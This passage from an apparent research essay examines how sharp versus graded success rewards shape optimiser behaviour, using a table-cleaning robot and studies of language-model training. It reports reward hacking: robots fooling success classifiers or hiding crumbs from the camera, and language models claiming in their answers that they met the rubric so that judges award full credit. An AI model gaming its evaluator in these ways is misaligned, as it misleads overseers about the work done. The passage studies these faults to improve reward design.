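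Both explanations could be partly right, and the 85 per cent figure doesn't show how much each contributes. A single model's ratings also vary between runs. Girrbach and colleagues had 12 judge models rate the same responses ten times each, with some randomness in the output. Even the most consistent models gave their most common rating only 70 to 80 per cent of the time, and some did so only 40 to 50 per cent of the time. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) measures the same sort of inconsistency across several text-generation tasks. Some of the disagreement on a panel could therefore be noise that would also appear between two runs of one model. Asking people for response sets on the same scenarios would help to separate the two explanations. If most people accept both verdicts, or different people accept different ones, the rule is open, but if nearly everyone accepts only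 the same one, the models are making mistakes.

Silent choices can also become permanent. Gur-Arieh and colleagues call this "interpretive lock-in", and one of their examples is social scientists who use language models to label posts as "toxic" and then analyse the labels as if they were facts. The same can happen with robot data, because developers use detectors to choose which attempts to train on. If a detector labels the toy at the mouth of the drawer a success, developers may train the next model on that video as an ordinary success, and they will have no record that the label was debatable.

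## What an optimiser does at a sharp boundary

Leaving borderline states out of a set of training photographs can matter even though they may be rare there, because they can become common once the classifier's score serves as a reward. Reinforcement learning searches for behaviour that earns a high reward with little effort, and the table that earns the full reward with the least effort is often a borderline one. A robot trained this way might leave nearly every table in a condition that few of the training photographs showed.

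### Where the robot stops

Suppose again that the table starts with 100 crumbs and that success is worth 1. The robot maximises its reward minus 0.005 for the time and energy spent on each crumb it removes. A hard reward with a cutoff of 12 is 1 if at most 12 crumbs are left and 0 otherwise. A graded reward is the fraction of the ten admissible cutoffs that the table satisfies, so it is 0.5 for a table with 12 crumbs.

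| Crumbs left | Cost so far | Hard reward minus cost | Graded reward minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | 0.40 | −0.40 | −0.30 |
| 12 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

With the hard reward, the robot does best to stop when exactly 12 crumbs are left, because removing ten more would add a penalty of 0.05 and no reward. With the graded reward, removing two more crumbs adds 0.1 to the reward and only 0.01 to the penalty, so the robot continues until 2 crumbs are left.

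The two rewards can lead to the same result. Suppose the last 12 crumbs are stuck in jam, and removing each one carries a penalty of 0.06. Under the hard reward, the robot still stops at 12. Under the graded reward, removing the next two crumbs would add 0.1 but incur a penalty of 0.12, so the robot also stops at 12. With the graded reward, it stops because a slightly clearer table isn't worth the effort, which is reasonable if the designer has set the penalties correctly.

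In general, the robot does best to continue while the extra reward per crumb removed (the slope of the reward) exceeds the cost of removing one more crumb (the marginal cost). The graded reward has an average slope of 0.05 per crumb through the borderline region, which is between 0.005 and 0.06. The hard reward has a slope of zero everywhere except from 13 crumbs to 12, where removing one crumb is worth 1. Once only 12 crumbs remain, any cost, even a millionth of the value of success, is enough to stop the robot.

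When the reward rises in steps, the robot has to look more than one crumb ahead. Going from 12 crumbs to 11 earns nothing under the graded reward, but going from 12 to 10 earns 0.1. The robot should stop only if no further amount of cleaning would be worth the effort. Both rewards are also flat from 100 crumbs down to 21, so a robot that considered one crumb at a time would never start. Grading the borderline region therefore doesn't help a robot that is still learning and keeps leaving 50 crumbs behind. The designer needs a separate measure of progress to help that robot.

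Stopping at 12 crumbs is a fault even though 12 is an admissible cutoff, because the robot meets that cutoff by the smallest possible margin every time. If instructors' own limits are spread evenly over the ten cutoffs, half of the instructors would reject every table the robot finishes. Someone who cleaned without counting crumbs would sometimes leave 9 and sometimes none, and most of those tables would satisfy most instructors.

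The designer may not have chosen the cutoff. Three classifiers learned different boundaries from the same photographs. If the designer used one of them as a hard reward, the robot would leave 7, 11 or 14 crumbs on every table, depending on the classifier.

### Fixed thresholds in practice

Some current systems use hard rewards from learned classifiers. *PAKT* (Johannsmeier and Narang, 2026) describes an NVIDIA system that trains a robot arm to insert parts such as memory modules. The reward is 1 if the classifier's score exceeds 0.85 and 0 otherwise. To collect training images, a person moved the arm by remote control and held down a button to mark success. Every frame recorded with the button down was labelled a success and every other frame a failure, so the person's timing decided where the boundary fell.

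Discounting also gives the robot a reason to cross the threshold and stop as soon as it can. Johannsmeier and Narang use a discount factor of 0.97, which makes a reward lose 3 per cent of its value with each time step of delay. The robot takes ten steps a second, so success one second later is worth about 26 per cent less. Once the robot has crossed the threshold, the reward gives it no reason to improve the result.

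None of this seems to have done much harm, since the trained robots succeeded in 98 to 100 per cent of test runs on the four tasks. One reason may be that the researchers deliberately included near misses among the failures, such as partly inserted or crooked modules. Another may be that "fully inserted" has a much narrower borderline region than "clear", because success means reaching the bottom of the slot, and a module that is only halfway in has obviously failed.

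The same threshold would matter more for crumbs. If the classifier's scores matched the share of admissible cutoffs, a threshold of 0.85 would let the robot stop at 4 crumbs, which is close to a strict boundary. The reward that Xie and colleagues used jumps at its threshold and then keeps rising, so even with a threshold low enough to accept 12 crumbs, it would give the robot a reason to continue down to 2.

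A model can also improve little beyond a threshold even when nothing penalises further improvement. In *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues (2026) studied tasks where results vary in quality, such as locating an object in an image. They point out that a reward with a single threshold gives a model no reason to improve a result that has already passed. Lowering the threshold makes success more common but doesn't change this. A model trained this way can do well at the chosen threshold and still do badly by higher standards.

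People also respond to sharp boundaries, though less completely. In *Behavioral Responses to Notches*, Kleven and Waseem (2012) studied income tax in Pakistan, where crossing into a higher bracket raised the tax rate on a person's whole income, a jump economists call a notch. If the rate rose from 5 to 6 per cent at 500,000 rupees, for instance, earning one more rupee would cost about 5,000 rupees in tax. Taxpayers bunched just below the notches, leaving too few people just above them. But among those who would have had more money if they had earned less, about 90 per cent of wage earners and 50 to 80 per cent of the self-employed did not respond. Kleven and Waseem attribute much of this to people misunderstanding the tax or being unaware of it. A 2008 reform let wage earners choose a schedule with gradual changes instead, similar to replacing a hard reward with a graded one, and the bunching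 at the old notches disappeared. The published version of the study, *Using notches to uncover optimization frictions and structural elasticities* (2013), concludes that notches cause large responses even among people who respond only weakly to ordinary changes in tax rates.

### A cutoff the robot cannot see

A designer can get the effect of a graded reward without giving up sharp cutoffs. Suppose she draws one of the ten admissible cutoffs at random for each run, and keeps both the cutoff and the reward hidden until the robot has finished. If n crumbs are left, the robot earns 1 when the cutoff is n or more. The chance of that is the share of cutoffs that are n or more, which is exactly the graded reward:

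expected reward with n crumbs left = P(cutoff ≥ n) = share of admissible cutoffs satisfied.

A risk-neutral robot, which maximises expected reward minus penalties, therefore behaves the same under both schemes. It cleans down to 2 crumbs when the penalty for removing each one is 0.005, and stops at 12 when the penalty for the last ones is 0.06.

Ramasubramanian and colleagues state the general result. For any reward r between 0 and 1, the expected reward equals the chance of exceeding a threshold τ, averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1:

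E[r] = ∫₀¹ P(r > τ) dτ.

This holds because a reward of 0.7, for example, exceeds 70 per cent of the thresholds. In this sense, any graded reward is an average of hard rewards.

So a sharp cutoff makes the robot stop at 12 only if the cutoff stays in one place where the robot can find it. An epistemicist could easily accept this. A robot that thought the ten cutoffs equally likely, and couldn't learn more, would clean just as far as one with a graded reward.

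The equivalence holds only if the designer redraws the cutoff during training and withholds the verdict until the end of each run. A robot that faces the same cutoff throughout training will discover it by trial and error. If the run finishes as soon as the table passes, the robot can remove crumbs until the reward arrives, and will leave 11 crumbs on average instead of 2.

The robot's attitude to risk also affects when it stops. Suppose removing each of the last 12 crumbs carries a penalty of 0.052. With the graded reward, the robot stops with 12 crumbs left because that gives it a certain 0.06, while cleaning until 2 are left gives it 0.04. With the hidden cutoff, stopping at 12 gives an even chance of 0.56 or −0.44. The average is still 0.06, but a risk-averse robot would probably prefer the certain 0.04 and keep cleaning. The hidden cutoff also slows learning, because the same table sometimes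 earns 1 and sometimes 0, so the robot needs many runs to find the average.

Ramasubramanian and colleagues maximise the average logarithm of the chance of exceeding each threshold, rather than the ordinary average. This gives a threshold more weight the less often the model passes it. A robot that nearly always left 12 crumbs and occasionally left 2 would learn mainly from the rare cleaner tables. In their experiments, this method helped models learn from good results that were too rare for ordinary training to build on.

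*Rubric Dropout* (2026) uses a related kind of randomness for language models. During training, it randomly leaves out some items from the rubric, the checklist a judge model uses to score an answer. This varies which standards apply, whereas the hidden cutoff varies how strict one standard is. Both are meant to keep a model from relying on satisfying one fixed set of tests.

Some randomness is accidental. Suppose changes in daylight shift a detector's effective cutoff among 8, 10, 12, 14 and 16 crumbs. A robot that can't predict the light will clean down to 8, because removing each pair of crumbs between 16 and 8 raises its chance of success by 0.2 for a penalty of 0.01. A robot that can close the curtains might instead set the light so that the cutoff is 16, and stop cleaning there.

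### Which faults sharpness causes

Closing the curtains is a different fault from stopping at 12 crumbs under fixed lighting. An optimiser has at least three ways to earn a reward that the instructor wouldn't have given, and a sharp boundary causes only one of them.

One fault is that the optimiser stops at the state that passes with the least effort. The detector may be working as intended, and the robot has made real progress, but it stops in the borderline region because further cleaning earns no more reward. A fixed, sharp boundary causes this fault whenever cleaning effort is penalised. A graded reward corrects it as long as each further bit of cleaning adds more reward than the effort penalty takes away.

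An optimiser can also leave the region where labels exist. Suppose the robot tips the table over, so that the crumbs fall on the floor. No training photograph shows a table on its side, and the classifier happens to score it 0.9. With a penalty of 0.05 for tipping the table, a hard reward with a threshold of 0.5 makes tipping worth 0.95, compared with 0.56 for cleaning down to 12 crumbs. If the reward is the score itself, tipping is worth 0.85, compared with 0.51 for cleaning down to 2 crumbs, so the robot tips the table under either reward. Using the score as the reward would help only if the mistaken score were moderate. At 0.5, for example, tipping would be worth 0.45 and the robot would clean.

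Fu, Singh and colleagues (2018) warned in *Variational Inverse Control with Events* that an agent can learn to exploit a success classifier just as it can exploit a hand-written reward. They compared three rewards on simulated tasks. The first came from a classifier trained once, on examples of success and on states that a randomly moving agent had reached. The second came from their method, VICE, which keeps retraining the classifier with the agent's latest states as negative examples. The third was a true binary reward, which was 1 inside the goal region and 0 outside it.

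| Average final distance from the goal | Classifier trained once | VICE | True binary reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving through a maze | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Four-legged robot crawling 3 m | 2.71 | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| Robot arm pushing an object | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.17 |

These figures are for the version of each task in which the agent should meet the goal at every moment. In the version where meeting it once was enough, the four-legged robot with the fixed classifier ended 3.93 from the goal on average, further away than it started.

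The true binary reward was as sharp as a reward can be, yet it beat the fixed classifier on all three tasks, so the classifier's mistakes seem to have mattered more than sharpness. The final distances don't show whether the agents fooled the classifier or its reward was too uninformative to learn from. VICE did better than the true binary reward on the crawling and pushing tasks, and Fu and colleagues think this is because its learned probabilities guided the agent towards the goal. A graded reward can therefore make learning easier, as long as the classifier is continually corrected. But the way VICE corrects its classifier is a problem for vague goals, because if a robot stops with 12 crumbs left, VICE adds that table to the negative examples even if the instructor would have accepted it.

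Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019) describe the mechanism more directly in *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*. The agent reaches states unlike those in the training data, and the classifier wrongly labels them as successes. Their reward was the logarithm of the classifier's probability, which often rises smoothly as the agent approaches the goal. The agent exploited the classifier even with this graded reward, and they reduced the problem by asking a person to label the highest-scoring states.

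The remaining fault is that the robot can change the detector's input without cleaning the table. Suppose it can push crumbs behind the cereal box, out of the camera's view, for a penalty of 0.001 each. All 100 crumbs stay on the table under either reward. The robot stops after hiding 88 with the hard reward but hides 98 with the graded one, because the graded reward keeps rising as the visible part of the table gets cleaner.

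Language models can do something similar with words. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes models that learned to claim in their answers that they were correct or met the rubric, and judge models sometimes gave these answers high scores. The judge scored each criterion separately, so partial credit was available, but this didn't prevent the problem. After 600 steps of training in one condition, all eight answers to the same prompt received full rubric credit in 41.2 per cent of cases. The researchers had a judge regrade the flagged answers with instructions to give no credit for such claims alone and to quote supporting text for each criterion it counted as met. This changes what the judge accepts as evidence, whereas smoothing the original scores would have rewarded the claims as much as before.

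Detectors biased towards reporting success, like some of those in FailBench, make the last two faults easier to commit because they give an optimiser more wrongly accepted states to find. Moving the threshold or replacing it with a slope may reduce the reward for some of those states, but it doesn't correct the detector's mistakes.

### Binary and graded rewards for language models

Several groups have also compared hard and graded rewards for training language models. One argument for graded rewards is that they can distinguish between attempts that a hard reward would score the same. Many training methods have the model attempt a task several times and reinforce the attempts that did better than average, so the model learns nothing if all the attempts earn the same reward. *What Broke & Why* (2026) compares a binary reward to two flat plateaus with a cliff between them. Eight attempts that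 leave between 2 and 12 crumbs would all be on the upper plateau under the hard reward, so training couldn't favour the cleaner ones. But according to the same paper, a binary reward is adequate when a task really is pass or fail and the model already succeeds some of the time.

Two direct comparisons of binary and graded rewards found almost no difference between them. *R3S* (2026) trained models to reason in several languages by rewarding their translations of mathematics problems. The binary reward gave credit if a translation led to at least one correct solution, while the graded one also gave half credit to translations that worked less well than the English original. Average accuracy was 47.4 per cent with the binary reward and 46.8 with the graded one. *Knowing When to Ask* (2026) trained a model to answer questions with the help of tools, and rewarded it either for matching the reference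 answer exactly or for how much its wording overlapped with that answer. The averages were 48.0 and 48.2, respectively. Both studies used questions with definite answers, where few results are borderline, so grading could help little.

In other experiments, graded rewards did worse than binary ones. Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, trained models to make fewer false claims. Their binary reward was 1 if a checking model found no contradiction between the answer and a set of retrieved documents, and 0 otherwise. The graded reward increased with the share of individual claims that the documents supported.

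| | Before training | Binary reward | Continuous reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims in long answers | 76.2% | 45.8% | 51.7% |
| Change in AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness | | −1.4% | −22.8% |

Chen and colleagues argue that a continuous reward gives partial credit for changes of style that mislead the scoring model, while a binary reward leaves less to gain from them. This is plausible, since under a hard reward a model has no reason to push its score higher once it has passed. However, the two rewards also differed in what they checked. The binary reward looked for contradictions in the whole answer, while the continuous reward extracted claims and looked for support for each. The binary reward was also strict, since a single contradiction meant failure, so it resembles a cutoff near the clear end of the borderline region more than a cutoff of 12 crumbs.

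Rubrics produce the most dramatic failures. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained a model on medical questions with a reward that added up points for separate checklist items. The model's score for covering the checklist rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on physician-written criteria that weren't used in training fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When told only that a baby had a fever, the trained model wrote more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case. One of them was that the advice to seek care shouldn't be buried in the text.

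A further test in the same work suggests that the damage came from letting easy items make up for a missing essential one, not from grading the reward. When the researchers grouped related items so that a group earned its points only if every item in it held, the score on the physicians' criteria recovered to 36.8. When they allowed four levels of credit within each group, the score was 36.3, so it hardly mattered whether each group's score was binary or graded.

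*LongTraceRL* (2026) found a smaller effect of the same kind. Its rubric gave credit for reasoning steps in problems about long documents. When wrong answers could also earn this credit, average performance fell from 59.0 to 57.1, and the models tended to list plausible names from the text instead of solving the problem.

Giving points for parts of a task differs from giving a graded score to a borderline result. The half-finished table with 50 crumbs left is a clear failure and earns nothing under the graded reward. A medical answer that omits the urgent advice is also a clear failure, however many other items it covers. These experiments give a designer good reason not to reward partial progress as if it were partial success, but they provide much less evidence about how to reward a result that reasonable people would be unsure whether to call a success.

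Better judges reduce the damage but don't eliminate it. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes cases where the judge misapplies the rubric from cases where it correctly applies an incomplete rubric. Using a stronger judge during training cut the fall in overall quality on medical questions from 2.26 to 0.95. Part of the remaining fall came from rubrics that rewarded completeness more directly than they penalised irrelevance and factual errors, which is a problem however sharp the boundary is.

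Even when the scores measure the right thing, very small differences between them may be noise. *Discretizing Reward Models* (2026) groups answers with nearly equal scores and gives every answer in a group the same reward. In a simulation that mixed a reward for following instructions with an irrelevant one for style, training on the raw scores led models to pursue style at the expense of the instructions. Training on the grouped scores largely avoided this. On three ordinary benchmarks the grouped scores were never significantly worse than the raw ones, and were often much better.

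These results suggest that a designer who can't tell whether a higher score means a cleaner table may do better with a few coarse reward steps than with either a single cutoff or the raw score. The graded reward in the crumb example already has ten steps, and it ignores any difference too small to change whether the table passes under some admissible cutoff. Rewarding a rise from 0.5 to 0.6 is useful when two more crumbs have gone. If the score rises because the sun has come out, the same increase rewards the robot for waiting for better weather.

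### The experiment that is missing

None of these experiments compared a hard reward with a graded one on states people had identified as borderline. The translation, question-answering and object-locating tasks all had reference answers, the robots had physical targets, and the medical study measured answers that had become clearly worse. The prediction that a robot will stop at 12 crumbs is therefore based on a derivation and evidence from related problems.

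A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers could photograph tables with different numbers of crumbs and ask many people whether they would accept "clear", "not clear" or both for each table. They could train a detector on the answers, then use it to train two robots. One robot would be rewarded for reaching a fixed threshold, and the other would receive the detector's score as its reward. If the derivation is right, the first robot's tables should cluster just inside the threshold, much as taxpayers' incomes cluster just below a notch, and the second robot's tables should be cleaner. The difference should disappear when the last crumbs are hard enough to remove. A new group of people would need to judge the finished tables from every side, with the cereal box out of the way, to avoid mistaking a robot that hides crumbs for one that cleans well.

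## Counting only clear successes

A robot that minimises effort will stop as soon as its classifier accepts the result, so a designer might set the threshold for success where nobody would object to it. She could reward only tables that are definitely clear and score every borderline table as a failure. The robot can act well without a correct verdict on every table, because it only needs a goal to aim at, and the definitely clear tables provide one.

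### A concept that is narrow and simple

*Conservative concept boundary*, a page on the AI alignment website Arbital, describes the aim as finding a simple rule that fits the examples and accepts as few things as possible. Suppose someone has a set of numbers in mind and says that 3, 5, 13 and 19 belong to it but 4, 14 and 28 don't. Many rules fit these answers.

| Rule | How many numbers it accepts |
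|---|---|
| All odd numbers | infinitely many |
| Odd numbers from 3 to 19 | 9 |
| Prime numbers from 3 to 19 | 7 |
| Only 3, 5, 13 and 19 | 4 |

A learner that looks only for simplicity will choose the first rule, which also accepts −1 and 9^999. The last rule is as narrow as possible, but it only lists the examples and accepts nothing new. A conservative concept resembles the two rules in between.

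Arbital's main illustration is the burrito problem. An AI system is given five burritos and five other things, and has to make a sixth burrito that is safe to eat. If none of the other things contained botulinum toxin, the simplest rule that separates the two groups need not exclude it. The designer could add a burrito poisoned with botulinum as a negative example, but the system might still use ricin or radioactive iodine. A narrow rule could exclude all three even if nobody had thought of them, because none of the five good burritos was poisonous. The rule must still allow a burrito that isn't molecularly identical to one of the five.

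The rule also has to apply to burritos themselves rather than pictures of them, since a poisoned burrito can look exactly like a safe one. Similarly, if a cereal box hides crumbs on a table, a photograph of the table may be as typical of a clear table as any in the training set, so a narrow boundary around images would still accept it.

A poisoned burrito, however, is a clear failure rather than a borderline case, even though it resembles the successes in every respect the labels covered. Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016) grouped the two problems in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* when they asked how a classifier could learn concepts that exclude "highly atypical examples and edge cases". A narrow boundary might deal with both, but a method that works for one may not help with the other.

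### Is this only a heavier penalty on false positives?

A commenter on the Arbital page asked whether a conservative concept is just a simple classifier that avoids false positives. Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that every classifier is meant to avoid them, and that the difficulty is that the training data may be ambiguous in ways nobody knows about. The learner then lacks the information to work out what the user meant, so it has to stay very close to the positive examples. A later commenter took this to mean that the proposal was roughly an ordinary classifier that penalizes false positives much more heavily than false negatives, perhaps a hundred times as much, and penalizes complexity as usual.

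Yudkowsky and the later commenter both seem to be right, but about different cases. If the training photographs again leave out the borderline tables, any boundary between the clear successes and the clear failures produces no false positives, so multiplying the penalty for false positives by a hundred still gives a penalty of zero. The simple classifier from earlier, which put its boundary at 11.5 crumbs, would move it by only about ln(100)/(2a) crumbs, where a is the steepness of its curve. At a steepness of 5, that is less than half a crumb, and the shift shrinks as training makes the curve steeper.

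The designer could add photographs of borderline tables with mixed labels. If nine people in ten call a table with 4 crumbs clear, the ordinary cross-entropy penalty is lowest at a score of 0.9. With the hundredfold penalty, it is lowest at 0.9 / (0.9 + 100 × 0.1), or about 0.08. The heavier penalty therefore produces a strict boundary where people have labelled the borderline cases, but it does not help with a table tipped on its side, which nobody has labelled.

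In *Open-Category Classification*, Alex Turner proposed penalising breadth directly, by adding a term to the training loss that grows with the share of all possible inputs the classifier accepts. For the crumb photographs, this would pull the boundary down to 2 crumbs even if nobody had labelled the middle. A comment on the post points out that if the loss were multiplied by the term instead, the classifier could reach a loss of zero by calling everything unknown. The share is harder to measure, because hardly any possible arrangements of pixels show a table. Turner therefore suggested measuring volume in a compressed representation learned by another network. The narrowest region would then depend on that representation, much as the boundary between 7 and 14 crumbs did. Turner did not test the idea.

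Christiano (2016) suggested another way to get the same result. The system would keep a probability distribution over what "burrito" means and make the thing most likely to be a burrito, rather than the most burrito-like thing. In the crumb example, if we ignore effort, this means satisfying as many admissible cutoffs as possible, so the robot again cleans to 2 crumbs or fewer. Yudkowsky doubted that this would always give a narrow concept. If the negative examples were stale burritos, the system might remove every trace of staleness and produce something very odd. It might also learn how people recognise burritos and then build a strange object whose appearance makes them certain that it is one.

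In a second comment, Christiano (2016) argued that designers may not need to work on narrow concepts. If a competent judge evaluates the burritos, a learner that can grasp the concept "definitely a burrito" will get more reward by making definite burritos, so ordinary training should teach it to do so. The hidden random cutoff worked this way, since the robot cleaned down to 2 crumbs without being given a strict classifier. Yudkowsky asked whether this assumed a tamper-proof judge that knew about every poison. Christiano answered that if the judge checked only about 1 per cent of the burritos, it could spend 50 times as much on each as the producer did. This is a good answer for crumbs, which a person can count, but it is less reassuring for faults that the judge could not detect with any amount of inspection.

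### Unanimity as a reward

A designer could base a reward on the supervaluationist's test of truth. The reward is 1 if the table passes all ten admissible cutoffs and 0 otherwise, which is the same as using the strictest cutoff, 2 crumbs. Requiring unanimity avoids a problem with majority rule, which can accept every part of a goal while rejecting the whole.

But the reward has only two values, so borderline tables get the same score as clear failures. This matters if the designer reuses the classifier for something the robot must avoid. If the instruction is "clear the table without scratching it", a classifier that detects a scratch only when a mark qualifies by every standard would let the robot leave any number of faint, borderline scratches. To be cautious about a prohibition, the classifier should count a mark as a scratch if it qualifies by even one standard.

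Designers have no list of admissible cutoffs, so the nearest practical equivalent is an ensemble, a group of models trained for the same job. Taylor and colleagues describe learners that keep every hypothesis that fits the labels well enough. They discuss using these hypotheses to choose what to ask a person, but a designer could also use them to reward only the states that all of them accept.

The strictness of a unanimity rule depends on which models are in the group. The three classifiers with boundaries at 7.1, 11.5 and 14.9 crumbs would all accept a table with 7 crumbs, though only seven of the ten admissible cutoffs accept it. Five copies of the middle classifier would accept a table with 11 crumbs. An ensemble samples the ways training could have turned out, which may not match the ways people could make the word precise. Training each member on a different person's labels would bring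 the two closer, but the group would then apply the strictest person's standard.

### Tests of worst-case ensembles

Most of the evidence comes from language models. Developers train a reward model on people's comparisons of answers, then use its scores to train the language model or select among its answers. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds and used the lowest of the five scores as the reward. This was meant to prevent one model's mistake from giving an answer a high reward when another model scored it correctly. They used a much larger reward model in place of human judgement, and in some runs they flipped a quarter of the training labels to imitate disagreement between people.

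Coste and colleagues picked the best of up to 12,500 answers by the minimum score across several reward models, and true quality never fell as they searched harder. It did fall when they used the average score and the labels were noisy. In reinforcement learning, taking the minimum reduced the problem but didn't remove it until they added a small penalty for straying from the original model. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times larger. They acknowledge that taking the minimum can reduce performance because it is so conservative.

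Taking the minimum makes sense only if the scores are comparable. A reward model trained on comparisons can add any constant to all its scores for a given prompt without changing its predictions, so the lowest score might come from the model with the lowest constant. A success detector that outputs probabilities doesn't have this problem. For reward models, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) corrected for it in *Helping or Herding?* by pulling the scores in each compared pair towards a sum of zero. Using preferences from real people, they found that the minimum did worse overall than the mean, the median, and the mean minus the standard deviation, although it did slightly better than the mean with smaller models on one summarising task.

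They also found faults that all the members shared, which no way of combining the scores could correct. One set of models rewarded answers formatted as lists. About 8 per cent of the answers in the training data had that form, but after training against the ensemble, about half of the language model's answers did. Another set rewarded long summaries, and the summaries doubled in length. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles tend to disagree near the decision boundary and to underestimate uncertainty far from the training data. Ensembles should therefore be more useful for borderline tables, which lie near the boundary, than for tables on their sides, where they are likely to be overconfident.

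In *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) had five judge models choose among 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics problems. Ranking answers by the judges' minimum score picked a correct answer for 13 problems, ranking by the mean did so for 12, and the best single judge did so for 9. The one-problem difference between the minimum and the mean is no evidence that the minimum is better. They also prove that agreement between judges can't reveal an error they all share. If every judge overrates lists by one point, the scores are exactly what they would be if lists really were one point better. In another of their tests, averaging four judges reduced error only about as much as averaging one and a half independent judges would.

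*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. It proves that an ensemble's result approaches the best possible one, at a rate of 1/√n for n members, if the members' errors cancel out on average. If the members share a bias, adding more only brings the result closer to what that bias favours. Designs that need less computation may increase this shared bias. The ensemble in *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) has one network body with several small output layers, and it did as well as a full ensemble in early experiments. But Eisenstein and colleagues got better results from members that differed from the start of pretraining than from members that differed only in the last stage. Despite the problem of shared bias, researchers continue to build on the method of taking the members' minimum score.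 *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) applies it to the rewards implied by several trained language models.

Robot detectors might make better ensembles, since the detectors tested on FailBench mostly made different mistakes. Suppose each of five detectors has a 20 per cent chance of accepting a tipped table. If their errors are independent, all five will accept it about 3 times in 10,000, but if they always make the same errors, they will do so 1 time in 5. Requiring unanimity also increases wrong rejections. If each detector independently rejects 5 per cent of spotless tables, an ensemble of five will reject 23 per cent and an ensemble of twenty will reject 64 per cent. Just one bad detector can make an ensemble reject nearly everything, as RoboFAC-7B would, since it classified 28 of 30 successes as failures.

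### Between the average and the minimum

A designer can choose something less severe than unanimity. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that the mean and the minimum are the two ends of one formula:

cautious reward = −β log E[e^(−r/β)],

where r is the reward according to a randomly chosen member and β sets the degree of caution. A very large β gives the mean, and as β approaches 0 the formula gives the minimum. If the members are the ten admissible cutoffs, the rewards are as follows.

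| Crumbs left | Mean | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0.84 | 0.23 | 0 |
| 12 | 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.07 | 0 |
| 20 | 0.1 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0 |

At β = 0.1 the reward is nearly as strict as unanimity, but it still ranks a table with 4 crumbs above one with 20.

A common shortcut subtracts a multiple of the variance from the mean, but Hahami and colleagues warn that the result can be lower than every member's score. At β = 0.1, the 12-crumb table would get 0.5 − 0.25/0.2 = −0.75, below the 0 for a table with 100 crumbs. A robot unsure whether it could finish cleaning would then do better to leave the table filthy.

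On their account, the minimum suits a designer who expects her reward model to be wrong in almost any direction. That is a stronger reason for caution about a tipped table than about 12 crumbs, because the lenient cutoffs aren't mistakes. An epistemicist may disagree, since she thinks all but one of the cutoffs are wrong, but even she has no reason to assume that the strictest is right.

### What strictness costs

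Strictness works well when removing each crumb carries a penalty of 0.005. The robot cleans down to 2 crumbs, just as it did with the graded reward. Strictness fails when the last 12 crumbs are stuck in jam and carry a penalty of 0.06 each. Removing the first 88 crumbs then adds up to a penalty of 0.44, and removing the next ten adds 0.60. The total penalty of 1.04 exceeds the reward of 1, so the robot does best to leave the table alone.

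| Penalty for each of the last 12 crumbs | Crumbs left with a fixed cutoff of 12 | With a graded reward | With a strict boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 12 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.055 | 12 | 12 | 2 |
| 0.06 | 12 | 12 | 100 |

The strict robot switches from leaving the table almost spotless to leaving it untouched when the penalty passes 0.056. Just below that point, it works too hard, incurring a total penalty of 0.55 for an improvement worth 0.5 under the graded reward. Just above it, the robot does no cleaning, even for an instructor who would have been content with 12 crumbs.

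The robot's behaviour also depends on when it discovers the jam. If it has already removed 88 crumbs, the effort spent on them no longer affects its choice. Finishing adds a penalty of only 0.60 and earns a reward of 1, so it carries on. It would stop with 12 crumbs left only if removing each one carried a penalty of more than 0.1. Its reward would then be 0, the same as if it had never started, even though half the admissible cutoffs accept the table.

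Some tables can't be made unambiguously clear. If 4 crumbs are stuck in the varnish, a unanimity rule scores every reachable state 0, so the robot has no reason to prefer 4 crumbs to 100. Christiano's rule handles this better, because the table with 4 crumbs is still the reachable state most likely to count as clear. A strict reward also slows learning, since a robot that explores at random will get down to 2 crumbs less often than to 12.

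### The edge inside the clear cases

Even with a strict boundary, the robot stops as soon as the table passes, so with the small penalty it leaves exactly 2 crumbs every time. Some people may doubt that 2 crumbs is a clear success, because "clearly clear" has borderline cases of its own (the higher-order vagueness discussed earlier). This is a minor problem for crumbs, since a mistake of a crumb or two near this boundary produces a table that nearly everyone would accept, and moving the boundary to 0 would take only another 0.01 of effort when the crumbs are loose.

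The more serious problem is that a concept can be narrow in one respect and wide in others. The concept "tables with at most 2 crumbs" includes tables whose varnish the robot has stripped with solvent. According to Arbital, a simple, conservative concept may still contain dangerous instances, and a powerful enough optimiser may find them. One suggested defence is to treat a state as unusual if no other state in the concept has the special property the optimiser was looking for, such as being reachable with almost no effort. But being planned by the system makes any outcome special in at least one way, so this definition might exclude everything.

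A second safeguard restricts how the system reaches the goal. Arbital calls this conservative planning. Asked for a burrito, the system would buy ingredients and cook them, as people normally do, rather than build one with nanomachines. A cleaning robot would wipe the table rather than tip it. But a system that keeps to familiar behaviour during one stage of training may not do so later. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that language models trained more conservatively on fixed data stayed closer to a reference model, but then exploited their reward more when training continued on their own new answers.

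The restriction can have exceptions. If an unusual step looks much better than the alternatives, the system can flag it and show it to the user before acting. A robot that found jam on the table could propose using solvent, and the user could refuse because she knows solvent can damage varnish. This relies on her recognising a bad step, which is easier with solvent than with a nanomachine.

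## Scores calibrated to human judgement

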